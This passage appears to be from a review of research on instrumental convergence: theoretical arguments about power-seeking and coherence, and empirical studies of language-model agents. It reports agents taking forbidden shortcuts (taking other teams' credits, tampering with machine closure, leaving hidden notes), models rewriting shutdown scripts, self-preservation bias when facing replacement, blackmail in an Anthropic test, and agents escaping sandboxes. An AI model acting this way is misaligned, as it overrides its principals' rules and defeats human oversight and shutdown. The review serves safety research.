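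Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. They concern an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, and even an agent that wants to save the whales benefits from having more options. Avoiding shutdown becomes part of a catastrophe only if the agent is already pursuing something that would disempower people. This objection is sound against using the theorems to argue for catastrophe, but weaker against the more modest forecast that agents will resist shutdown. Such resistance would matter even in a harmless agent, because developers rely on being able to switch their systems off.

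Thorstad's Dreamland also threatens the modest forecast, because replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless states reverses the count. The best reply is to count only the differences that matter to the agent's goal. Suppose the goal depends on whether the agent is in Dreamland, place A or place B, but not on which sheep it is counting. The 98 dream states then share one reward, and Dreamland is best in a third of assignments instead of 98% of them. This reply also explains why developers couldn't make an agent safe just by offering it Dreamland, since an agent that wants something in the outside world would find nothing it wants there. But the reply works only if the forecaster already knows which differences matter to the agent.

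Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, three quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not pick his values by shuffling them. Similarly, an agent that would accept shutdown doesn't necessarily have that goal by luck, since its training may have made the alternatives very unlikely.

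A defender can answer that people have long experience of how upbringing shapes human values, but far less of how training shapes the values of an AI system. The count may then serve as a starting estimate for someone who knows nothing else. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes instils the wrong goal. He cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. But he regards such failures as typical of very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that training favours certain goals over their rearrangements, but a written answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model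 would do as an agent with real tools.

Training could instead make unwanted goals more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an advanced system with unwanted goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and that the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals. Counting possible goals cannot show whether training makes unwanted ones more or less likely, because a count leaves out how likely training is to produce each goal.

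### Different goals, different means

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are random and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average.

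Every number can be reflected about the average, so that if the average is 5, a 7 becomes a 3. The reflected desires are as probable as the originals, but they reverse Sia's preference between any two acts. So as long as two acts differ in their expected consequences, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them preserves her life or makes her richer. For example, Sia may want to calculate the digits of π and dislike any interruption, even one that would bring her more computers.

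This is compatible with the theorems. In the small world where Sia can either shut down or enter a room and settle in A or B, she is as likely to prefer shutdown to A as A to shutdown, and the same goes for B. But two of her three plans begin by entering the room, so if each plan is equally likely to be the best, she enters it two times out of three. Gallow finds this bias himself and describes it as a tendency towards choices that allow more choices later.

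Gallow finds two other tendencies. One is that Sia tends to keep her present desires. For example, she may be certain to choose A if she changes them, but still able to choose A or B if she keeps them. She is then comparing one outcome with the better of two, so the odds favour keeping her desires. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of shared subgoals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

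Sia also tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, at least if her desires follow a normal distribution. The value of an act with many possible results is an average over those results, so it is usually less extreme than the value of an act with one certain result, and less often the highest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. The effect is small, and it doesn't clearly favour power, because new technology or a better mind might make the future harder to predict.

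Keeping more choices open is also different from staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Nearly all the plans begin with roulette, so a Sia with randomly chosen goals who commits to a plan in advance will probably play. A forecaster who equated keeping choices open with self-protection would wrongly expect her to take the safe option.

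Much of the disagreement is about how finely an agent's goals can distinguish between outcomes. Gallow lets Sia care about which act she performs as well as what it brings about, so no two acts count as leading to the same outcome. He thinks this is realistic because a real agent might dislike the act of seizing power itself. Someone who thinks trained agents care mostly about results will expect more convergence, but Gallow concludes that only empirical work on the desires of trained systems can settle such questions.

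In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid assuming that an agent's desires are random. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely, whatever else the goal involves. The agent therefore has some reason to make human intervention less likely, provided it regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect people to correct its mistakes. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of this pressure but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Resisting might set back the agent's goal more than complying would.

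### When great power is within reach

Tarsney makes the limits of convergence easier to see by defining it in terms of a random agent. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of utilities and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. A kind of advantage is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1.

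Tarsney's result for options that widen an agent's possibilities in every direction is a case of absolute convergence, and it doesn't depend on counting goals. Whatever the agent could achieve with the narrower option, it could do slightly better with the wider one by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is true of every utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another, so Thorstad's objection to rearranged goals doesn't apply. However, few options widen an agent's possibilities in every direction.

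Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, prefers to rule out the bad outcome. This gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 if it raises the probability of a good outcome instead. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers to raise the probability of its favourite, because that gives it 1/2 and ruling out an outcome gives it only 1/3. Neither option gives more power to both kinds of agent, so a forecaster needs to know which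 kind is more common to predict the choice.

The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain nearly complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy, and slightly less power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of such power. He thinks it may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky.

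Even then, whether the agent should seek power depends on its present prospects. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power gives the agent its best outcome (utility 1) if it succeeds and its worst (utility 0) if it fails. The agent should try only if its chance of success is greater than the expected utility of carrying on as it is. An agent that already expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%, while one that expects 0.1 needs a chance above 10%. At a 50% chance of success, only the second would try, although both have the same reason to want power.

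Tarsney also allows that an agent could have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, and one such aversion, if strong enough, rules out absolute convergence. More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for another. In his example, friends who would each accept any pizza topping the others suggested all have absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and won't defer are more likely to compete. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

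### Weighing the goals

A forecast requires the probability that training produces each goal, as well as the number of goals on each side. Suppose the swapping argument gives every goal that favours shutdown n distinct partners that avoid it, and that no goal favouring shutdown is more than w times as likely as any of its partners. Leaving ties aside, the probability that the trained agent avoids shutdown is then at least:

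n / (n + w)

If n is 99 and all the goals are equally likely, so that w is 1, this gives 99%. If training makes a goal that favours shutdown up to 99 times as likely as each of its partners, so that w is 99, the guarantee falls to 50%. If w is 10,000, it falls to about 1%. The agent might still avoid shutdown, but counting goals would no longer give us a reason to expect it.

Nobody has derived w from the details of a training process, and it could differ greatly between situations. Developers who reward an agent for accepting shutdown in many settings presumably raise w in similar settings, but perhaps not in unfamiliar ones. The value of n is also uncertain, since it depends on which differences between states can matter to the agent's goals. A forecaster also needs to know how much the agent would gain by staying on, what it would lose by resisting, and whether it objects to resisting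 as such. This all applies only if the system has goals stable enough to guide its choices in situations it has never encountered.

Researchers could estimate some of these quantities by training many agents with different rewards and starting conditions, then placing them in unfamiliar situations where they can accept or avoid shutdown. The share that avoided shutdown would reflect the effects of training that the theorems leave out. Researchers could use that share to predict how often other agents from the same training process would avoid shutdown in similar situations. The theorems would mainly help them choose which situations to test.

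## How often language-model agents preserve themselves or gather resources

Researchers can put existing language-model agents in situations where the agents could protect themselves or take extra resources, and count how often they do. If the instrumental convergence thesis describes these agents, such behaviour should appear under many different goals, and more often when it helps the agent reach its goal. It should also become more common as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent is better at noticing a useful step and carrying it out.

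### Seven jobs with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models ordinary office jobs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with its own files, policies and tools. Each of the seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut, which the prompt never mentions. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, but it can also find a tool that moves credits from another team, which requires the finance department's approval. In the other six tasks, the agent can:

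- draw on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass
- submit a computing job under an account that isn't the assigned one
- override a maintenance stop to finish a software rollout
- disable the cost controls that are about to end a training run
- tamper with the scheduled closure of the machine it is working on
- leave hidden notes for its own future sessions

Some of these shortcuts are standard examples of self-preservation or resource gathering, and others are included for comparison. No task involves a threat to delete the model itself.

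Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the resulting files and records, so the score didn't depend on the agent's account of what it had done. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that the researchers added by hand. A later audit, done largely by other language models, confirmed a shortcut in 83 of the 86.

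Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. Together, these two Google models accounted for 66.3% of the cases. The other eight models had a combined rate of 2.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut, although zero cases in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%.

The Gemini models took the shortcut more often than the others in every task, so the behaviour appeared under all seven goals, but the credit transfer, the software rollout and the closing machine produced 73 of the 86 cases. The benchmark also changes the goal and the shortcut together, so a high rate in one task could be due to either. A cleaner test would offer the same shortcut to agents with many different goals. Users assign all of these goals, so the results don't cover goals that an agent might have picked up in training without anyone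 knowing.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

The eight conditions change the agent's circumstances but keep the task the same. Each condition covers 210 runs. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the policy forbids the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
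| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, in existential terms | 3 |
| The policy permits the shortcut, which helps | 17 |
| The policy permits the shortcut, which doesn't help | 1 |
| The policy forbids the shortcut, but the official route can't finish the task | 37 |

The best test of whether usefulness matters is to compare the two conditions in which the policy permits the shortcut, because they differ only in whether the shortcut helps to complete the task. Agents took the useful shortcut 17 times and the useless one once, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The two counts should have been similar if agents took shortcuts merely because they were available.

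Blocking the official route had an even larger effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points over the baseline. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. The rate therefore depended much more on what the shortcut could achieve than on how urgent the prompt sounded. The size of the rise is specific to these tasks, since an agent can take a forbidden shortcut only if it can find one.

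The overall rate of 5.1% combines very different situations. When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%. Agents tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases that the audit confirmed. In 69 of them, they had also opened the relevant policy or a document that marked the boundary.

In one run of the credit task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 500 credits short after scaling down services. It took the missing credits from another team and noted that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later. In another run with the route blocked, GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall but reported it and left the task unfinished.

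The incentive was also easy to outweigh, at least partly. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and providing an approved way to report that the task was stuck.

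These results support the prediction about usefulness, but they don't show why the agents responded to usefulness. A habit of using whatever tool clears an obstacle could produce the same counts as deliberate planning. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users' interests. They found clear signs in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts that a model suspected it was being tested, though a model could suspect this without writing it down.

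### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

A single sentence telling models to allow a shutdown had an even larger effect in the best-known shutdown experiments, which the research organisation Palisade Research ran in 2025. Models had to solve a series of arithmetic problems on a computer. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without that sentence, and still interfered in 7 of 100 with it.

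Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that much of this resistance to shutdown was due to ambiguous instructions. Even when Palisade told models to allow the shutdown, it also told them to finish the problems and didn't specify which instruction took priority. The researchers rewrote the prompt so that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then complied in every run, even when told that a newer model would replace them. They also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

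BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, published a small replication that found the same pattern. o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's original instruction to allow the shutdown, but never with the clarified instructions. However, Chin reports that xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in about 90% of runs after Palisade had strengthened its own instructions.

The reanalysis is good evidence against the idea that these models resisted shutdown because they valued survival for its own sake, but it doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on that motive. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its arithmetic has the same reason to stay on as Omohundro's chess robot. When shutdown no longer interfered with the task, that reason disappeared and so did the resistance, as the prediction about usefulness implies.

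Safety researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Some argue that if a goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also limit it, so developers can tell an agent that accepting shutdown always comes first. Others argue that an agent can be dangerous without a lasting wish to survive, because it could work out in each new task that staying on would help. Developers would then have to foresee every conflict between a task and human control. The 2025 experiments can't settle this, because the researchers already knew which conflict they had to resolve.

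### Choosing between oneself and a replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation by looking for inconsistent decisions. Asking a model whether it wants to survive is a poor test, because its developers may have trained it to say no. Each model saw the test scores of two AI systems, one already in use and one that might replace it. The possible replacement scored higher on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement.

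A model can reasonably recommend keeping the old system if the improvement is too small to justify switching, but its answer shouldn't depend on which system it is playing. Migliarini and colleagues counted the cases in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but recommended the replacement when it played the replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

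The bias was strongest when the replacement led by less than two points, and it shrank as the lead grew. With a small lead, models in the role of the old system often invented switching costs, which they dismissed in the other role. A larger lead makes such excuses harder to defend, and it also means giving up more by keeping the old system. The models' recommendations responded to that loss, but the study didn't vary how much staying in use would help a model achieve anything, so it supports the prediction about usefulness only indirectly.

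It is also unclear how much of the bias is self-preservation. A model may simply argue for whichever side it is assigned, as a debater would. Migliarini and colleagues compared each model's recommendations as the old system and as the replacement with those it made as a neutral judge with no stake in the outcome. For most scenarios and models, the replacement's recommendations were closer to the judge's, so the inconsistency came mainly from the old system resisting replacement. But when the replacement's lead was small, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, as a neutral judge, sided with the old system, which suggests that the replacement was overstating its own case.

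A low score doesn't always reflect good judgement either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the role of itself and considered real competitors, it agreed to be replaced by nearly all of them, including some with worse test scores.

### Does the behaviour rise with capability?

In questionnaires from 2023, larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Later results are mixed.

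In Migliarini and colleagues' results for 23 models, the correlation between bias and score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, is about −0.2, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly less biased. Longer reasoning also tended to reduce the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. But longer reasoning may also help a model recognise a test. Telling the reasoning version of one Qwen model that it was being evaluated cut its bias from 33% to 20%, while the version without extended reasoning hardly changed.

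Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model through its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. The model writes one response to each scenario, and a second language model judges whether the response shows the behaviour. The test does not measure what a model does with real tools. Some scenarios invite the behaviour, such as one that includes a request for steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

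The model was the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. It showed the behaviour in 25.0% of scenarios after learning to imitate worked examples, and in 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the rate rose to 46.1% near step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end. More than half of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% came before reinforcement learning began.

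The height of the peak is uncertain. A second judge scored the same responses and agreed with the first on only 55% of the items at step 200, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. They agreed on 88% at the end of training. There were also only 76 items, so changing one verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

The later stages of reinforcement learning lowered the rate in OLMo-3, but greater size raised it. The 32-billion-parameter version had a higher rate than the smaller one both before preference training (35.5%) and at the end (22.4%). Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the same test on two sizes of Qwen3 and found no such pattern. When the prompt discouraged the behaviour, the larger instruction-following model had a rate of 2.8% and the smaller one 4.2%, a difference of about one response. The wording of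 the prompt had a much larger effect than size, and the larger model's rate rose to 81.7% when the prompt encouraged the behaviour.

Developers can also make a particular behaviour less common while their models improve. In a 2025 Anthropic test, an agent learned from a company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Chin reports that Anthropic later cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that more recent Claude models blackmail at a rate at or near zero. The rate in a test like this therefore partly reflects how hard the developer has worked to reduce the behaviour.

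### Evidence from real use

Most of these experiments are artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

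Incidents at AI companies in 2026 provide less controlled but more realistic evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get past them and sometimes succeeded. In one case, it published a result on a public website although it had been told to share it only on Slack. The rules of the benchmark it was working on called for public posting, so it had conflicting instructions, much like the models in the shutdown experiments. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after further training and with closer monitoring.

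Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) covers a more serious case. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and afterwards deactivated a research prototype. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during security evaluations and gained unauthorised access.

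In these incidents, agents gained access that nobody had meant them to have, but this doesn't show that they wanted access or survival for its own sake. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found them too willing to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal. When it disclosed this, the company had found no evidence that the agents had motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

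OpenAI's long-running model suggests one way capability could matter. A persistent model has many more chances than one that stops early to discover what it could do by going around a restriction, and short tests could miss this. But the companies' accounts leave out how many similar runs passed without trouble, so they can't show how fast the rate is rising, if it is.

Of the three predictions, the one about usefulness has held up best, at least for goals that users assign. The behaviour also appeared under many goals, but so unevenly that its rate on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another. The rate has not risen consistently with capability. Whether the task can be finished by permitted means, and how that particular model has behaved in similar situations, are more useful for forecasting what a new agent will do than the model's size or its score on a general test.

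## The argument that avoiding sure losses makes an agent maximise expected utility

Many results about power-seeking assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Developers don't build language-model agents to do this, so the assumption needs a defence, usually a coherence argument. Its premises are that an agent whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes suffer a loss it could certainly have avoided, that a capable agent will learn to avoid such losses, and that only an expected-utility maximiser chooses consistently. If this argument worked, it would give a macroscopic law that needed almost no inputs, because the law would apply to every sufficiently capable agent, whatever its design.

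### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can describe. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Below, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

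| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Comparisons carry over along a chain | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for 0 < p < 1 |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q between 0 and 1 |

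An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome ω, such that:

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ X(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ Y(ω)u(ω)

Here X(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under lottery X, so each sum is an expected utility. Levine adds that u is unique apart from its scale. For any positive a and any b, au + b describes the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

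An observer can therefore set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and measure the rest. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If A is the best outcome and C the worst, B has a utility of 0.7. A 50:50 lottery between B and C then has an expected utility of 0.35, and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C has 0.40, so the agent should take the second even if nobody has offered it that choice before. With ten outcomes, eight such measurements would be enough to predict its choice between any two lotteries over them.

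This only works for an agent that satisfies the axioms, and the theorem gives no reason to think that any agent does.

### Three cents poorer

Money pumps are meant to show why avoiding sure losses makes an agent maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 cents, and a trader offers it three swaps.

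| Swap | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Cents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and one cent | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and one cent | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and one cent | A | 97 |

The agent now has A again but is three cents poorer. After 33 rounds, it has A and one cent. No utility function over the three items fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's version, in which a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

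An agent can also lose money by violating independence. Suppose it prefers a certain $1,000 to a 90% chance of $1,200, but prefers a 9% chance of $1,200 to a 10% chance of $1,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed with a 90% chance of nothing, so independence rules out this reversal. Suppose also that the agent has a 10% chance of getting to play, and that a switch determines which of the first two options it will get if it does. The switch is set to the certain $1,000, and the agent pays a cent to move it to the gamble. If it then gets to play, it pays another cent to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, the agent loses one cent if it doesn't get to play and two cents if it does.

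Both examples assume an agent that looks only one step ahead. If the agent with the switch foresaw that it would pay to move the switch back, it wouldn't pay to move it in the first place. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, counts an argument as a money-pump argument only if the agent would take a loss even when it knows every coming offer. Otherwise the fault could lie in the agent's planning instead of its preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives an argument of this stricter kind for each of the four axioms.

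### From avoided losses to a forecast

In 2007, Omohundro turned the idea into a forecast about AI. He offered a version of the theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", where a vulnerability is anything that makes a system lose resources without benefit. A system that can improve itself has an obvious reason to remove such vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky argued more broadly in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that many different theorems point to the same structure, and that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit it must be defeating its own purposes somewhere.

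Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* explains why the forecast is about how an agent will look to people. If people could spot an inconsistency that causes losses for an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could spot it too. It would then correct the inconsistency or decide that the correction wasn't worth the trouble. Either way, people shouldn't expect to find a weakness they could exploit. This expectation rests only on the agent's competence, like the chess spectator's forecast that Kasparov will win.

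Shah accepts this much, but denies that the usual conclusions follow, such as that the agent will pursue goals in the world and resist anyone who interferes.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's objection extends to whole policies the earlier point that some reward function fits any sequence of actions. Let h be the complete history of what an agent has observed and done, and let a be an action it could take next. Define:

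U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and any other policy gets less. It therefore maximises U, even if all it does is twitch. The agent in the money pump can be described as a maximiser in the same way. If it values going round the circle, it paid three cents for something it wanted, just as someone pays to ride a Ferris wheel that brings them back to where they started.

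Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so they don't apply if an observer sees only one certain course of events. The only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, which the observer can meet by ranking whatever the agent did above everything else it might have done. Any behaviour is then consistent with the claim that the agent will maximise the expected value of some utility function.

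A utility function that fits an agent's past behaviour also does not determine what the agent will do next. A twitching robot's record fits Shah's U, but it also fits a wish to twitch as many times as possible. A robot with that wish would have reason to guard its motors and power supply. Levine adds that the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and beliefs. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

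The claim rules out some behaviour once we restrict what utility can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) assumes a world without chance, in which the agent's values depend only on the state at some final time. Suppose an agent ends in state X when it could have reached Y, but from another starting point ends in Y when it could have reached X. Both choices can maximise the same utility function over final states only if X and Y are equally good. An agent caught in the money pump also fails to maximise utility if its final state includes its money and it prefers having more.

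This restriction leaves out a lot that a real agent might care about. In the office experiments, for example, an agent might refuse to take another team's credits because that would break a rule. Such an agent cares how a result comes about, and a utility function over final states can't represent that unless the final state includes a record of what the agent did. But the more detailed the record is, the less the restriction rules out, and with enough detail it rules out nothing.

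Ngo (2019) examined the dispute more closely in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* and broadly agreed with Shah, though he found the issue more complicated than Shah had presented it. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* defends the other side. It accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals.

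### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Thornley disputes an earlier step, the move from avoiding losses to having a utility function at all. The weak point is the assumption of completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two different ways, so completeness is not trivial, even though the agent has to do something when it faces them.

An agent that has no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot as soon as someone adds a dollar to it. In Thornley's example of a preferential gap, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. No utility function can describe this, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar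 would have a higher utility than the album, assuming that the extra dollar is worth anything. An agent with even one preferential gap therefore can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

Gustafsson's money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, is meant to show that an agent with preference gaps can lose money. Suppose the agent has the egg and can swap it for the album. If it does, it can then pay one dollar to swap the album back for the egg. It has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both. It would then have the egg but one dollar less than if it had refused both swaps, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

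But the agent's preferences don't force it to accept. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it can keep the album or accept a better egg, but it must refuse the egg minus a dollar. If it keeps the album, it has something it doesn't consider worse than the egg, so it has lost nothing.

An agent that follows the rule never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can plan backwards from them. Suppose it can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if the agent prefers B to C but the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. In that case C is also worse than A, by transitivity, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A at the start and never faced the choice between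 B and C.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that the philosopher Petersen developed this reply into a formal rule for choosing over time, under which agents with incomplete preferences are safe from money pumps. They argue that this casts doubt on one of Gustafsson's principles, Decision-Tree Separability. Thornley's rule plainly violates this principle, which is roughly the idea that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has already passed up.

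A forecast depends more on whether AI agents will obey the principle than on whether rationality requires it. An agent that keeps a record of its decisions could easily follow Thornley's rule instead, but one that forgets the early part of a long task might not, and could then end up with the loss that Gustafsson describes.

The failure of this pump would also weaken Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness. Thornley reviews the other results cited as coherence theorems and finds that none supplies the missing argument for completeness. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses for certain, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoidable losses with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are already complete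 and transitive.

In the discussion under Thornley's post, Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions and offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and never loses money on a series of moves that ends where it began. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand money to move from world 3 back to world 1. Shah pointed out that this set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

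Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out circles of strict preference. An agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C, has no such circle but still violates transitivity. The two agreed that completeness has to be assumed, and that coherence alone can't show that AI is dangerous. They still disagreed, mostly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by leaving the assumption out.

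### Agents with gaps or rules by design

Developers might want an agent with incomplete preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes an agent that has preferences between courses of events of the same length but none between a shorter course and a longer one. Shutdown makes the course shorter, so the agent has no preference that would lead it to give something up to delay shutdown. No utility function represents this agent's preferences, because they are incomplete.

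Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest something similar for general assistants. Suppose an assistant adds up its rewards across all the requests it receives, and gets 10 for an easy request and 6 for a hard one. It then gains 4 by persuading its user to make the easy request instead, even if it handles each request as intended. The incentive disappears if the assistant has complete preferences within each sequence of requests but none between different sequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to build large systems with such gaps in their preferences.

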